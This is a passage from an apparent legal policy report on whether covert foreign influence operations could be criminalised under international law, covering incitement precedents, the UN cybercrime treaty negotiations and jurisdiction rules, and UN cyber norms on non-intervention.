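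The convention did not create an international crime. It left each government to police its own transmitters and gave nobody the power to try a foreign announcer. The governments that worried people most stayed out. The United Nations' *International Convention Concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace*, the official record of its membership, does not list Germany, Italy or Japan. Belgium signed but insisted that the treaty did not affect any right it had to jam improper foreign broadcasts.

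The convention's later history is more discouraging. The UN accepted the Soviet Union's ratification for deposit in February 1983, and the accessions of Hungary and East Germany in 1984. The Soviet Union reserved the right to take any measures to protect its interests, even against actions that did not break the convention, and refused to let a court settle disputes without its consent. The Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain gave notice of withdrawal between 1982 and 1985. France said that its new broadcasting law, which ended the state's monopoly, did not appear compatible with the convention.

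The phrase about internal order probably attracted the Soviet bloc because it could describe Western stations that broadcast news to the bloc's citizens. A government with private broadcasters could not easily promise to control what they said. The convention still exists, and Liberia joined in 2005, but it has not become a basis for prosecuting anyone. Its broad wording favoured governments that controlled their media, and a similarly worded offence of foreign influence probably would too.

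### Incitement to genocide

International courts have convicted people for speech, but only on narrow grounds, as cases from Nuremberg and Rwanda show. Julius Streicher published *Der Stürmer*, an antisemitic weekly that repeatedly called for the extermination of the Jews. He held no post in the organizations that carried out the killings. The International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him of crimes against humanity in 1946 because he kept inciting murder while knowing that Jews were being killed in the East, and he was hanged that October.

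Hans Fritzsche, whom the same tribunal acquitted, looks much more like the staff of a modern influence operation. He was a popular radio commentator who ran the radio division of the propaganda ministry. The judges found that he sometimes broadcast false news, but not that he knew it was false. For example, he repeated the navy's false claim that no German submarine was near the British liner *Athenia* when it sank. His speeches were antisemitic, but they did not urge persecution or extermination, and the judges thought he wanted to rouse support for Hitler and the war. The Soviet judge dissented, and a German court later sent Fritzsche to a labour camp under the denazification laws. The judges who acquitted him did not treat state propaganda, even dishonest propaganda in an aggressive war, as enough for an international crime.

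The 1948 Genocide Convention made "direct and public incitement to commit genocide" punishable, whether or not anyone acts on it. The UN tribunal for Rwanda applied this rule to the media in *Nahimana et al.* Ferdinand Nahimana had helped found RTLM, a radio station that told listeners during the 1994 genocide where to find Tutsi to kill, and Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the trial judges convicted both men and a third defendant, and treated the station's hate broadcasts from before the killings as part of the crime.

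The appeals judges took a narrower view in 2007, holding that hate speech is not by itself direct incitement to genocide. RTLM had stirred up ethnic hatred before the massacres began on 6 April 1994, but the prosecution had not proved that it had directly called for genocide by then. Nahimana's conviction for incitement rested only on broadcasts after that date, which he could have stopped, and the judges cut his life sentence to 30 years. They did allow courts to consider how the audience understood coded language at the time, such as some broadcasters' use of "work" to mean killing.

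Incitement to genocide can be defined mainly because its definition relies on that of another crime. Governments had already agreed on what genocide is, so they only had to describe a call to commit it. A court asks whether the speaker publicly called for genocide, intending that people commit it. It need not decide whether he told the truth, used his real name or took foreign money. An offence of foreign influence has no comparable crime to rely on, because a campaign usually wants its audience to vote a certain way or adopt an opinion, and both are lawful.

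### Three offences that might survive

A narrow offence has the best chance if it is based on something already wrong in nearly every country. Three candidates meet that test reasonably well, but none covers much of what influence operations do now.

A crime of incitement to atrocity would extend the rule on incitement to genocide to crimes against humanity and serious war crimes. The International Criminal Court's treaty makes incitement a separate crime only for genocide. Someone who urges others to commit a different atrocity is guilty only if those people commit or attempt it. To satisfy article 19, this modest extension would have to keep the requirements of directness and intent that the Rwanda tribunal's appeals judges enforced.

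A crime limited to calls for atrocities would cover almost none of the foreign campaigns that companies have exposed. The Russian operation that OpenAI rated most serious in October 2026 was one level below operations that call for violence. The best-known case that comes close was a domestic one in Myanmar. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that hundreds of the country's military personnel had run Facebook pages disguised as fan sites and used them to spread hatred of the Rohingya. A prosecutor would still have to find posts that called for atrocities and not only for contempt.

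An offence of **impersonating election authorities to mislead voters** would cover anyone who poses as an electoral commission and gives a false date, place or method of voting. A court can check these facts without judging anyone's politics, and the lie interferes with the right to vote, which article 25 of the ICCPR protects. Requiring prosecutors to prove an intent to stop people from voting would protect satirists. Even American law, which is unusually protective of political lies, appears to allow such an offence. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead voters about voting procedures.

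In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Federal regulators fined Steve Kramer, the consultant responsible, six million dollars, but a jury acquitted him of voter suppression and of impersonating a candidate. The proposed offence would not have covered Kramer either, because he was an American posing as a politician. Nor would it cover the Russian emails in Peru, which imitated an education authority, or the false claims of electoral fraud that circulated before Spain's election in November. Most foreign campaigns try to change how people vote rather than mislead them about where to vote, so this offence too would apply to a small share of them.

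**Large-scale use of stolen accounts** is the easiest offence to define, because the law would punish the break-in rather than the message. Bannelier reported that all states in the UN cybercrime talks accepted offences that require a computer, such as illegal access. The new offence would add the use of many hijacked accounts in one campaign, with a minimum number high enough to exclude a teenager who takes over a friend's profile. The offence would apply equally to a political campaign, a fraud or an advertising scheme, so a government could not easily use it against exile media that use their own accounts.

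Some campaigns would fall within this offence. The American newsroom ProPublica reported in 2020 that a network of Twitter accounts promoting the Chinese government's line included accounts stolen from ordinary users abroad. There seem to be no public figures on how common this is. Operators can avoid the offence by opening new accounts, as the AI agents in the Iranian and Chinese campaigns did, although an old account with real followers is more useful to them. The employee at State E's airport would not have committed this offence if his firm had created its own accounts.

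American prosecutors faced the same limits in 2018, when they charged the Internet Research Agency and 13 Russians over the 2016 campaign without accusing anyone of lying to voters. The charges were conspiracy to defraud the United States by obstructing the agencies that regulate foreign political activity, and bank fraud, wire fraud and identity theft, since some defendants had used real Americans' personal details to open accounts.

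## What states accepted and refused in the UN cybercrime treaty

Between 2019 and 2024, governments negotiated the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which set out a worldwide list of online crimes. Several governments wanted the list to include false or subversive speech. The convention is the best available evidence of which online acts most states will agree to punish and how much jurisdiction they will allow one another's courts. Negotiators dropped the speech offences without a formal vote, so the evidence of governments' views on those offences comes from proposals, objections and some late votes on human rights safeguards.

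### Russia's campaign for a new treaty

The Council of Europe already had a cybercrime treaty, the 2001 Budapest Convention, which 82 countries have joined, including the United States, Brazil and Nigeria. According to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, an explainer by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, Russia helped prepare that convention but was the only Council member that never signed it. Russian officials had concluded that one article infringed their country's sovereignty, which a former Council official calls a misreading.

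Russia then wrote a rival treaty. It presented a first draft in St Petersburg in July 2016, at a forum that the FSB, its domestic security service, sponsored for heads of security and intelligence agencies. In October 2017 its ambassador brought a text to the UN. The title now referred to combating "information crime" instead of "cybercrime", which suggested a wider subject, since information includes what people publish.

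In December 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to write a cybercrime treaty. *Jurisdictional Creep* (Scher-Zagier, 2025) traces the negotiations that followed. Russia's first co-sponsors were Belarus, Cambodia, China, Myanmar, Nicaragua, North Korea and Venezuela. Finland, speaking for the EU, warned that starting without broad agreement would be "highly divisive", and the United States said the plan would undermine existing cooperation. The opponents took part anyway and supplied most of the committee's vice-chairs. The committee planned seven negotiating sessions in less than two years, a fast schedule for such a broad treaty.

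### The speech offences

The main dispute was whether the treaty should cover only crimes that are impossible without a computer, such as hacking, or also crimes that a computer merely makes easier, such as fraud or incitement. Western governments wanted it to cover the first kind and little else. Scher-Zagier defends this narrow approach by pointing out that no treaty deals with crimes committed by car, although criminals often use cars.

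Russia was the only state to submit a complete draft before the substantive talks began. It dated from July 2021, and four of its articles concerned content. Every member state would have had to make the following acts crimes:

- incitement to subversive or armed activity
- terrorism offences, including the "justification" of terrorism
- extremism, which included spreading material that calls for illegal acts out of political, ideological or religious hatred, and humiliating people online because of their race, language or religion
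- creating and using digital information that a user could mistake for information he already knows and trusts

The article on subversion had the most obvious potential for abuse. It would have applied to a foreign agent who stirs up a riot, but a government could also have used it against an opposition leader who calls for a general strike.

The last article on the list comes closest to describing the methods of an influence operation. Scher-Zagier reads it as covering anything a government considers misinformation, because prosecutors would not have had to prove an intent to mislead. The wording also describes ordinary phishing, in which a fake bank page collects passwords, and Russia may have had that in mind. But it closely fits Doppelgänger's copied news sites, so Western governments turned down a text that would have covered one of the Russian campaigns they most object to.

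Russia and India both proposed broad offences. India wanted to criminalise electronic messages that are "grossly offensive" or meant to cause annoyance or inconvenience. Belarus, Burundi, China, Nicaragua and Tajikistan formally supported Russia's proposals in 2022.

By January 2023 the negotiators had separated the proposals with broad support from those in dispute, which included Russia's content offences. China then proposed another content offence. The Record's *China proposes UN treaty criminalizes ‘dissemination of false information’* gives the text, which would have obliged states to punish anyone who intentionally and unlawfully publishes false information that "could result in serious social disorder". It mentioned natural and man-made disasters as examples. Disorder would not have had to follow for someone to be convicted, and each government's own courts would have decided what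 was false. A resident who reported more deaths in a flood than the authorities admitted could have faced trial.

Britain argued that the treaty's offences should not undermine freedom of expression. The UN human rights office told the committee that governments had already used cybercrime laws to restrict speech too broadly, for example on extremism and public morals. Microsoft, one of nearly 200 outside organisations that the committee admitted to the talks, asked states to leave extremism and terrorism out of the treaty. The EU wanted to limit the offences to crimes that depend on computers.

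Russia defended its proposed articles on terrorism and extremism until the end of the negotiations. In a March 2024 paper, it argued that terrorists rely heavily on the internet and that states cannot cooperate against them effectively unless they all criminalise the same acts. This is a reasonable argument for common offences, but it is weaker for extremism, which, like terrorism, has no agreed definition.

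States also argued over the title. In February 2024, Russia and nearly twenty other countries were still asking for it to refer to the use of technology for criminal purposes in general. The chair, Algerian diplomat Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, eventually joined a short title and a long one with a semicolon.

### The eleven offences that remained

The United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) contains the treaty's final text. Articles 7 to 17 list eleven offences, none of which punishes false or subversive speech as such. Most follow the Budapest Convention closely, and the additions concern grooming, intimate images and money laundering.

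| Offences | What they could reach in an influence operation |
|---|---|
| Illegal access and illegal interception | Hijacked accounts and stolen emails |
| Interference with data or with a computer system | An attack that knocks a news site offline |
| Misuse of devices, including passwords | Buying stolen passwords in order to take over accounts |
| Forgery | False electronic documents, if the forger wants people to rely on them for legal purposes |
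| Theft or fraud | Lies that cost someone property, if the liar dishonestly seeks a financial gain |
| Child sexual abuse material and grooming | Nothing typical of such campaigns |
| Sharing intimate images without consent | A stolen private picture of a candidate, but apparently not an AI-made fake |
| Money laundering | Handling the proceeds of the other crimes |

The entry on intimate images follows from the treaty's definition, which requires a recording that was private when it was made. An AI-generated fake does not meet that requirement, though a state may cover such fakes in its own law.

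The forgery article might cover the forged emails to schools in Peru if a court accepted that an instruction to hold an event has a legal purpose, but it would not cover a copied newspaper page. The employee stopped at State E's airport would have committed none of the eleven offences if his firm had opened its own accounts and stolen nothing.

The fraud article is the broadest. Besides tampering with data or systems, it covers deception about facts that leads someone to do what they would not otherwise do and makes a person lose property. Singapore appears to have supplied the idea for this clause. The chair acknowledged that it had considerably extended the offence in *Explanatory notes on the Updated draft text of the convention* (2024), which she prepared with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Scher-Zagier fears that a government could use the clause against a company that warns customers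 about forced labour in a competitor's supply chain, by calling the warning a lie told for profit. The clause is much harder to apply to election propaganda, because the firm that runs a campaign gets its money from its client, not from the voters it deceives.

Article 4 requires states to punish crimes under other UN treaties they have joined when people commit them online, but it creates no new offence. Incitement to genocide is the clearest example of such a crime involving speech.

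The treaty applies to individuals and companies. According to CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime*, the chair stressed that the treaty was meant to prohibit conduct by people, not to regulate governments, which discuss their own behaviour in cyberspace in separate UN talks.

### Evidence of "serious crimes" and the safeguards

The treaty's rules on cooperation could still cover speech offences. States must help one another collect electronic evidence of the eleven offences and of any other "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each state sets its own sentences and so decides which of its offences qualify. Britain's crime of foreign interference, which has a maximum sentence of 14 years, would count. Insulting the president would also count in a country that set the maximum sentence at four years or more.

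The cybercrime treaty takes its definition of a serious crime from the UN's 2000 treaty on organised crime. The 2000 treaty applies only to crimes that cross borders and involve an organised group seeking material gain, which excludes most political conduct. The cybercrime treaty has no such conditions. Several delegations worried about this, so the chair added a paragraph to article 6 that bars interpreting the treaty as permitting the suppression of human rights, including freedom of expression.

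The vote on that new paragraph was the closest the committee came to voting on speech. On 8 August 2024 the chair asked the committee to approve the whole text by consensus. Iran objected, demanded separate votes on seven deletions, and lost them all. Its motion to delete the new paragraph failed by 23 votes to 102, with 26 abstentions. Russia, India and Egypt voted to delete it, and China abstained. Algeria, Bangladesh and Laos voted with the Western states to keep it.

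Iran also lost a motion to delete article 24, which requires each state to protect human rights when it uses the treaty's investigative powers, by 11 votes to 110. A third motion would have deleted the right to refuse legal help when a request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnicity. China, India and Russia voted for it, but it failed by 25 to 109.

The margins show that few governments would openly vote against a free speech clause. They are weaker evidence that the majority cares much about free speech, since many delegations probably wanted to protect a compromise they had spent years on. The committee then approved the text without a vote. The General Assembly also adopted it without a vote on 24 December 2024 (United Nations, *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime*, 2024).

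The safeguards depend mostly on the state that receives a request for help. It may, but need not, refuse if the act is not a crime under its own law or if helping would harm its sovereignty or security. Scher-Zagier notes that the human rights articles have no enforcement machinery of their own.

### Who may try a suspect

Article 22 sets out which states may try the eleven offences. Suppose the employee in the invented case had committed one of them by using hijacked accounts, and every state involved had joined the treaty.

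| Paragraph | Ground | Must or may a state have jurisdiction? | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Offence on its territory | Must | State A, where he worked |
| 1(b) | Offence on its ship or aircraft | Must | None |
| 2(a) | Victim is its national | May | Any state whose citizens owned the accounts |
| 2(b) | Offender is its national, or a stateless person living there | May | His home state |
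| 2(c) | Certain steps abroad towards laundering money on its territory | May | None |
| 2(d) | Offence against the state itself | May | State D, if he broke into government accounts |
| 3 | Suspect is present, and it refuses extradition only because he is its national | Must | His home state, if he gets back there |
| 4 | Suspect is present, and it does not extradite him | May | State E |

The article has no clause basing jurisdiction on a crime's effects. China had wanted to give priority to the place where the consequences occur, which would have favoured State D, the target of the campaign. D has to show that the account owners are its citizens or that the state itself was attacked, or else rely on its own law, which paragraph 6 allows without prejudice to general international law.

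Paragraph 4 comes closest to universal jurisdiction, because it would let State E try a foreigner for an offence that had no link to E. Unlike the rule on piracy, it covers only the offences in the treaty, rests on the consent of the states that join, and gives E no power to look for suspects elsewhere. Article 5 also forbids one state to do police work on another's territory.

The article is also weaker than the hijacking convention. When a state does not extradite a suspect, it must establish jurisdiction over him only if he is its own national. E could change its law to let its courts try a foreign traveller, but it would not have to.

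Some governments wanted broader jurisdiction. Egypt proposed what Scher-Zagier calls essentially universal jurisdiction over organised groups' offences that have serious consequences in another country. Russia's 2021 draft would have required a state that held a suspect and did not extradite them to send the case to prosecutors "without any exception", even if the crime had happened abroad. This duty would have applied when the victim was a national of the state requesting extradition, or a company with a permanent office there.

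Russia's draft combined a duty to extradite or prosecute with offences of subversion and extremism, which would have created something close to a worldwide system for prosecuting hostile speech. A critic of the Russian government who changed planes in a member state could have faced extradition to Russia or prosecution in that state. Other states showed little interest in the duty and rejected the offences.

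### The clause on victims

Scher-Zagier argues that article 22 already goes too far in paragraph 2(a), which allows passive personality jurisdiction. Most countries that claim this power limit it to terrorism and other serious violence. The Budapest Convention does not mention it. The cybercrime treaty allows it for any offence the treaty covers, however minor.

Negotiators gave the clause little thought. It is copied from the organised crime and corruption treaties, which the UN secretariat had included in a survey of useful models. Delegations discussed jurisdiction in closed informal meetings and changed the chapter very little, though they removed companies from the list of victims.

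His main example is an American journalist who finds that a US company has left a database open and reports that it exposes Russians' personal data. Russia could call this illegal access to a computer, claim jurisdiction because the people affected are Russian, and ask Turkey to arrest her when she passes through Istanbul on holiday.

A similar dispute arose in 1886, when Mexico imprisoned an American editor, A. K. Cutting, for an article in a Texas newspaper that insulted a Mexican business rival. Mexico relied on a statute covering offences against Mexicans anywhere in the world. The American secretary of state protested that on this basis no American editor could safely visit Mexico.

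Scher-Zagier objects that such prosecutions override the choice of the journalist's own country not to punish her, that people cannot know the criminal law of every country whose citizens they might affect, and that governments will write broad offences to reach foreign critics. He also argues that the clause is unnecessary, because a country that suffers substantial damage from hackers abroad can claim jurisdiction based on effects within its territory, or on the protective principle if the damage threatens its vital interests. He worries that wide ratification would help turn the power into customary law, so that countries which have long resisted it could no longer object.

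The legal scholar Geoffrey Watson defended the principle in 1993, arguing that a state that does not intend to prosecute has no good reason to object when the victim's country does. He also doubted that the principle makes abuse much easier, since a government that wants to harass a foreigner can always claim that the person threatened its security. The *Tallinn Manual*, an academic study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts the principle for certain types of offences if states show due regard for other countries' sovereignty and for fair procedure. The jurisdiction scholar Kenneth Gallant points to cases in which nobody knows where the crime took place. Scher-Zagier replies that investigators usually have to work out the place before they can identify the culprit.

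For real break-ins the clause seems defensible. Someone who steals a stranger's password knows that this is a crime almost everywhere, and the government protecting him may not want to try him. The journalist's case is troubling mainly because a state may define illegal access so loosely, and states could read the deception clause in the fraud article just as loosely. Scher-Zagier would limit the principle to violent crimes that every country punishes, which would rule out the journalist's prosecution but also most prosecutions for hacking. Requiring that the act be a crime where it took place would protect her while ruling out fewer hacking prosecutions. He rejects that requirement because two repressive governments with similar laws could still prosecute each other's dissidents.

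Influence operations would rarely trigger the clause, because a deceived voter is not the victim of any of the eleven offences. The exception is an operation that uses stolen accounts. If a campaign hijacked accounts in thirty countries, thirty governments could claim jurisdiction to try the people behind it. This is the closest the treaty comes to letting most of the world try an influence operation, though each government would still need a victim of its own.

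### Signatures, ratifications and the proposed protocol

The treaty opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. Propp (2026) reports in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* that 96 countries had signed it by early December 2026. They include Britain, Canada, Australia and two-thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States. Only three had ratified it, and no state has to apply any of these provisions until the treaty takes effect, 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

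Russia, which asked for the treaty, is dissatisfied with it. Meduza reported in August 2026 that the government would submit it to parliament for ratification by the end of the year with reservations, statements that exclude or modify a provision for one state. The content of the reservations was not yet public. Reservations to the human rights articles would fit Russia's votes in 2024.

The dropped offences may still be added through a supplementary protocol. A protocol is a separate agreement attached to a treaty, and states can choose whether to join it. The resolution that adopted the treaty requires the committee to negotiate one covering further crimes, among other things. The committee is due to hold its first session on the protocol in Vienna in January 2027 and a second in New York the following year.

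*What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) summarises several of the proposals that governments submitted during 2026. Russia's draft, submitted in June, covers extremism, public disorder, statements about history and the criminal use of AI. It ends with a catch-all article that would preserve the power to punish any other intentional unlawful act online that causes substantial harm. A state could apply that article to almost any kind of speech.

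China's August proposal, the most directly relevant to AI-enabled campaigns, would criminalise intentionally spreading false information with the help of AI. Companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could also be liable if they knew or should have known that criminals were using their services. The offence would cover many of the fake videos that circulated before the American midterm elections. Like any ban on falsehood, it would also cover satire, but it would not cover a campaign built on accurate stories. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the treaty already applies to crimes committed with new technology, so a government that wants an AI offence should first show what existing law does not cover.

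The opponents now have more allies outside the West. CADE's *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements* reports that Brazil, Nigeria and Ecuador support continuing the process but want a limited protocol, and that Brazil warned against offences that lack enough international agreement. The EU asked for evidence of a gap in the law before anyone drafts new offences. Norway objected to offences in which technology does not change the nature, scale or impact of the act, and Britain and New Zealand took similar positions. The United States argued against negotiating additions to a treaty that has not yet taken effect.

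In January 2026 the committee failed to agree on rules of procedure for the future conference of member states, largely because of a dispute over how far civil society groups may take part. GI-TOC, a research group that studies organised crime, reported that discussion of the protocol would have to wait until those rules are final. The committee will discuss the rules again when it meets in January.

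## What UN cyber norms say about covert campaigns

The cybercrime treaty prohibits certain conduct by individuals online. Diplomats discuss limits on what governments may do to one another in a separate series of UN talks, which grew out of a resolution that Russia proposed in 1998. In those talks, a group open to every UN member agreed by consensus that covert information campaigns can threaten international peace and security, which the treaty does not say. The governments that accepted this statement still disagree about whether the law already forbids such campaigns and whether a new treaty should.

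### From eleven norms to a permanent forum

Small groups of government experts did the early work on UN cyber norms. In 2015, experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on eleven "voluntary, non-binding" norms for states' use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), listed in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Most protect computer systems and the people who maintain them. For example, a state should not damage another's critical infrastructure or attack the teams that respond to computer emergencies. None mentions propaganda, false accounts or elections.

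Two of the norms still bear on influence operations. One is that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts using ICTs", meaning acts that break a state's obligations under international law. The other is that states should respect human rights online, including freedom of expression. The experts also wrote, in a separate chapter on existing law, that states "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts using ICTs", so a government may not hire a firm to commit them. But the rules on territory and proxies apply only to campaigns that break international law, and the experts did not address whether an influence operation would.

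In December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on all member states to be guided by that year's Group of Governmental Experts report on state behavior in cyberspace. Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 American presidential election followed within a year.

The next expert group failed to reach consensus in 2017, and the talks then split into two parallel processes, according to *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. One was another expert group, with members from 25 countries. Russia and its allies had proposed the other, a working group open to every UN member. Both reported in 2021.

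The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021) contains a passage on covert campaigns that was not in the 2015 report. It describes "a worrying increase" in governments' use of "covert information campaigns" against the institutions and stability of other countries. It says such campaigns undermine trust, could escalate conflicts and may harm individuals. The report also gives electoral processes as an example of critical infrastructure, which one of the norms protects from damage. That norm helps against an attack on a voter register, but not against a campaign that only misleads voters, because it damages no infrastructure.

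A second open-ended working group finished in July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) repeats the passage almost word for word and extends it to countries in transition or emerging from war. Governments also expressed "particular concern" about activity meant to interfere in other states' internal affairs. In a separate paragraph on AI, they noted that large language models and other generative models had "reduced barriers to entry" for malicious activity, including "AI-generated malware and deep fakes". Neither paragraph mentions AI agents that run false accounts.

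Both paragraphs are in the chapter on threats. Governments did not add a norm against covert campaigns to the existing eleven. Their recommendation on threats was to keep discussing them, along with possible joint measures.

States will discuss cyber norms in a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, which the General Assembly endorsed after the working group ended. The forum decides by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. At its first session, in March 2026, members elected El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, as chair (Digital Watch, *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027*). Iran and Russia then asked for changes to the draft agenda, and the session ended without agreement on it (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*).

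The UN Global Mechanism held its first full session in New York from 20 to 24 July. Delegates discussed threats, norms, international law, trust-building measures, and help for countries with weak defences. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information security association. The EU's diplomatic service emphasised practical action in EEAS's *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session* (2026), and the first threats it named were ransomware and attacks on hospitals and infrastructure.

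The Mechanism's two specialist groups are due to meet from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. One will discuss specific security problems and the other training and assistance. Egypt, Brazil and El Salvador wanted a third group on international law, as they explained in the United Nations' *Compendium of statements in explanation of position* (2025). Without it, no part of the Mechanism is specifically responsible for working out when a covert campaign breaks the law.

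### Two meanings of information security

Western governments usually talk about cybersecurity, by which they mean protecting networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers the effect of information on a society. On that view, a news report can be a threat even if it reaches its readers lawfully and every computer works as it should.

Russia, China and four Central Asian states wrote this idea into a binding agreement in 2009, through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security bloc. The agreement lists the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and "spiritual, moral and cultural environment" among the main threats.

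In 2011 Russia and China, with Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, proposed a code of conduct to the whole UN. States would have promised to help curb information that undermines other countries' stability or their spiritual and cultural environment. A revised version in 2015, which Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also sponsored, dropped that wording. States would still have promised not to use ICTs to interfere in other states' internal affairs or undermine their political, economic and social stability, and to curb information that incites separatism or extremism. The expert groups of 2015 and 2021 each mentioned the code in one sentence, which said they had noted the proposal.

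Russia also wants a treaty. Its 2011 draft convention on international information security listed psychological campaigns meant to destabilise another country's society as one of the threats. In April 2023 Russia and several other states submitted a new outline to the UN, and Russia repeated its call for a convention when the working group finished in 2025.

The promise about stability in the 2015 code describes many influence operations well, but it also describes the BBC's Persian service, a foreign grant to an exile newspaper, and a human rights group's report on a rigged election. It does not require the information to be false or its source to be hidden. Western governments have resisted such language since long before the internet. In 1981 most of them voted against a General Assembly declaration that obliged states to abstain from "hostile propaganda" for the purpose of interfering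 in one another's affairs.

They may also have less principled reasons. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used false accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's vaccine in the Philippines. A government that runs such campaigns has something to lose from a binding ban, as Russia would if other states enforced one against it.

Governments disagree about whether to negotiate a treaty, and the split is not simply Russia and China against the West. Eleven states, including Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, complained in 2025 that the working group had done too little to develop binding obligations. Russia called it unacceptable to apply existing international law automatically to information and communications technologies, and cited the cybercrime treaty as proof that new law was needed. Israel saw no need for a new binding instrument and wanted governments to agree first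 on how existing law applies. Egypt wanted more discussion of existing law without ruling out a treaty. The working group's report leaves room for all these positions by mentioning binding obligations as a future possibility, "if appropriate".

Every government accepted the passage on covert campaigns despite these differences, probably because of its wording. "Covert" excludes open broadcasting, and the passage covers only what states do, so Western governments could accept it without treating private speech as a threat. It names no campaign, so each government could assume that it referred to somebody else's. No government objected to it in the statements they filed afterwards. The United States, for instance, dissociated itself from four other paragraphs, over references to gender and the UN's development goals.

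### Non-intervention and coercion

Unlike the norms, the rule of non-intervention is binding law. The International Court of Justice gave the standard account of it in 1986, when it ruled on Nicaragua's suit against the United States for supporting the Contras, a rebel army. A state breaks the rule when it uses "methods of coercion" to sway decisions that another country is entitled to make freely, including its choice of political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy.

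In *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had broken the rule against intervention by arming and training the rebels. It did not find that the American trade embargo or cuts in economic aid broke the rule, although both put heavy pressure on Nicaragua's government. This precedent makes it harder to argue that a network of false accounts is coercive.

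A covert election campaign easily meets the first half of the test, because choosing a government is the clearest example of a matter reserved to the state. The second half, coercion, is harder to show. Pijpers applies the test to Doppelgänger and its copied news sites. He finds that the operation was deliberate, manipulative and meant to change European policy on Ukraine, but he thinks it is hard to argue that it left French or German voters no choice. He accepts that such activity could become coercive if it surged during an election.

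Michael Schmitt, who directed the work on the *Tallinn Manual*, argued in 2018 that secrecy itself might make a campaign coercive. In his view, Americans who read the Russian accounts in 2016 lost some freedom of choice because they took the writers for fellow citizens and so could not fairly weigh what they read. The argument has some merit, since most legal systems do not treat consent obtained by fraud as real consent. But a deceived voter can still choose any candidate on the ballot. The argument would also make a campaign coercive if it fooled a few hundred people, which is hard to reconcile with the court's view of the embargo.

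In 2023, Marko Milanovic distinguished two forms of coercion that lawyers often confuse. A state can use extortion, threatening harm unless another government changes its policy, or it can take away that government's control over a decision, as when hackers alter a vote count. A covert campaign makes no demand, so it is not extortion, but it may take away control, depending on what it does. Sending a false polling date to a million voters comes close, because the state can no longer hold the election it planned. Persuading the same people with invented stories is much further from taking away control.

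Governments' published positions differ along similar lines. The table applies them to a typical campaign of false accounts and invented stories, and the last column contains inferences from each position.

| Government | What it counts as intervention | Would a typical campaign qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | Interfering with a country's ability to hold an election, or manipulating the results | Probably not |
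| Netherlands, 2019 | Compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily | Probably not |
| France, 2019 | Digital interference that harms or may harm France's political, economic, social or cultural system | Possibly |
| Iran, 2020 | Manipulating elections, or "engineering" public opinion on the eve of one | Yes, close to a vote |
| New Zealand, 2020 | Among other things, long and coordinated disinformation that seriously undermines a pandemic response | Only if the effects are serious |
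| Germany, 2021 | Among other things, disinformation that incites riots and so seriously impedes an election | Only if it leads to disorder on that scale |
| Britain, 2022 | Depriving a state of its control over matters it may decide freely | Possibly |

Iran has the broadest position on elections, but Iranian hackers sent threatening emails to American voters about two months after its armed forces published that position. This suggests that a government's published positions are an unreliable guide to what it will do.

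Britain's wording reflects its unusual position, held since 2018, that respect for sovereignty is not a separate binding rule for cyber operations. It therefore needs a broad definition of coercion to cover harmful operations that other states would call breaches of sovereignty. Pijpers thinks Doppelgänger might be a prohibited intervention under that broader definition. Even then, the claim looks weak without evidence that the campaign deprived a state of control, and the study of Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign found no measurable effect even on votes.

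The *Oxford Statement* on information operations, which a group of international lawyers signed in 2021, takes a wider view of the law. It says that states must not conduct information operations that violate sovereignty, non-intervention or human rights, or that incite violence, and that they have duties to protect people from such operations by others. It is a useful list of rules that could apply, but anyone invoking the rule of non-intervention still has to show coercion.

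Pijpers thinks a complaint based on sovereignty would be stronger. On his account, a state violates another's sovereignty if it interferes with functions that belong to government, such as holding elections, even if it damages no equipment. He concludes that Doppelgänger violated sovereignty, provided that Russia controlled it. The forged emails to schools in Lima may be an even better example, because the operators gave instructions in the name of a public authority.

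The Netherlands, Canada, France, the EU and the African Union agree that sovereignty is a binding rule online, but their debate has mostly been about intrusions into computer systems. France treats any intrusion into its systems as a violation, while Germany and the Netherlands do so only if the effects are more than negligible. Opening social media accounts the way any other user does is not an intrusion.

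Most covert campaigns are therefore not clearly unlawful under the law between states, and this also weakens the UN rules on territory and proxies. If the campaign in the hypothetical case was lawful, State A did nothing wrong by letting the firm operate in its territory, nor did State B by hiring it.

### From a norm to a crime

Even if governments agreed that any covert election campaign is an unlawful intervention, State E's prosecutors would have no crime to charge the employee with, because the rule of non-intervention binds states rather than individuals. If State D could show that State B was legally responsible for the firm's work, it could demand that B stop and make amends. It could also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful steps such as suspending a trade obligation to B.

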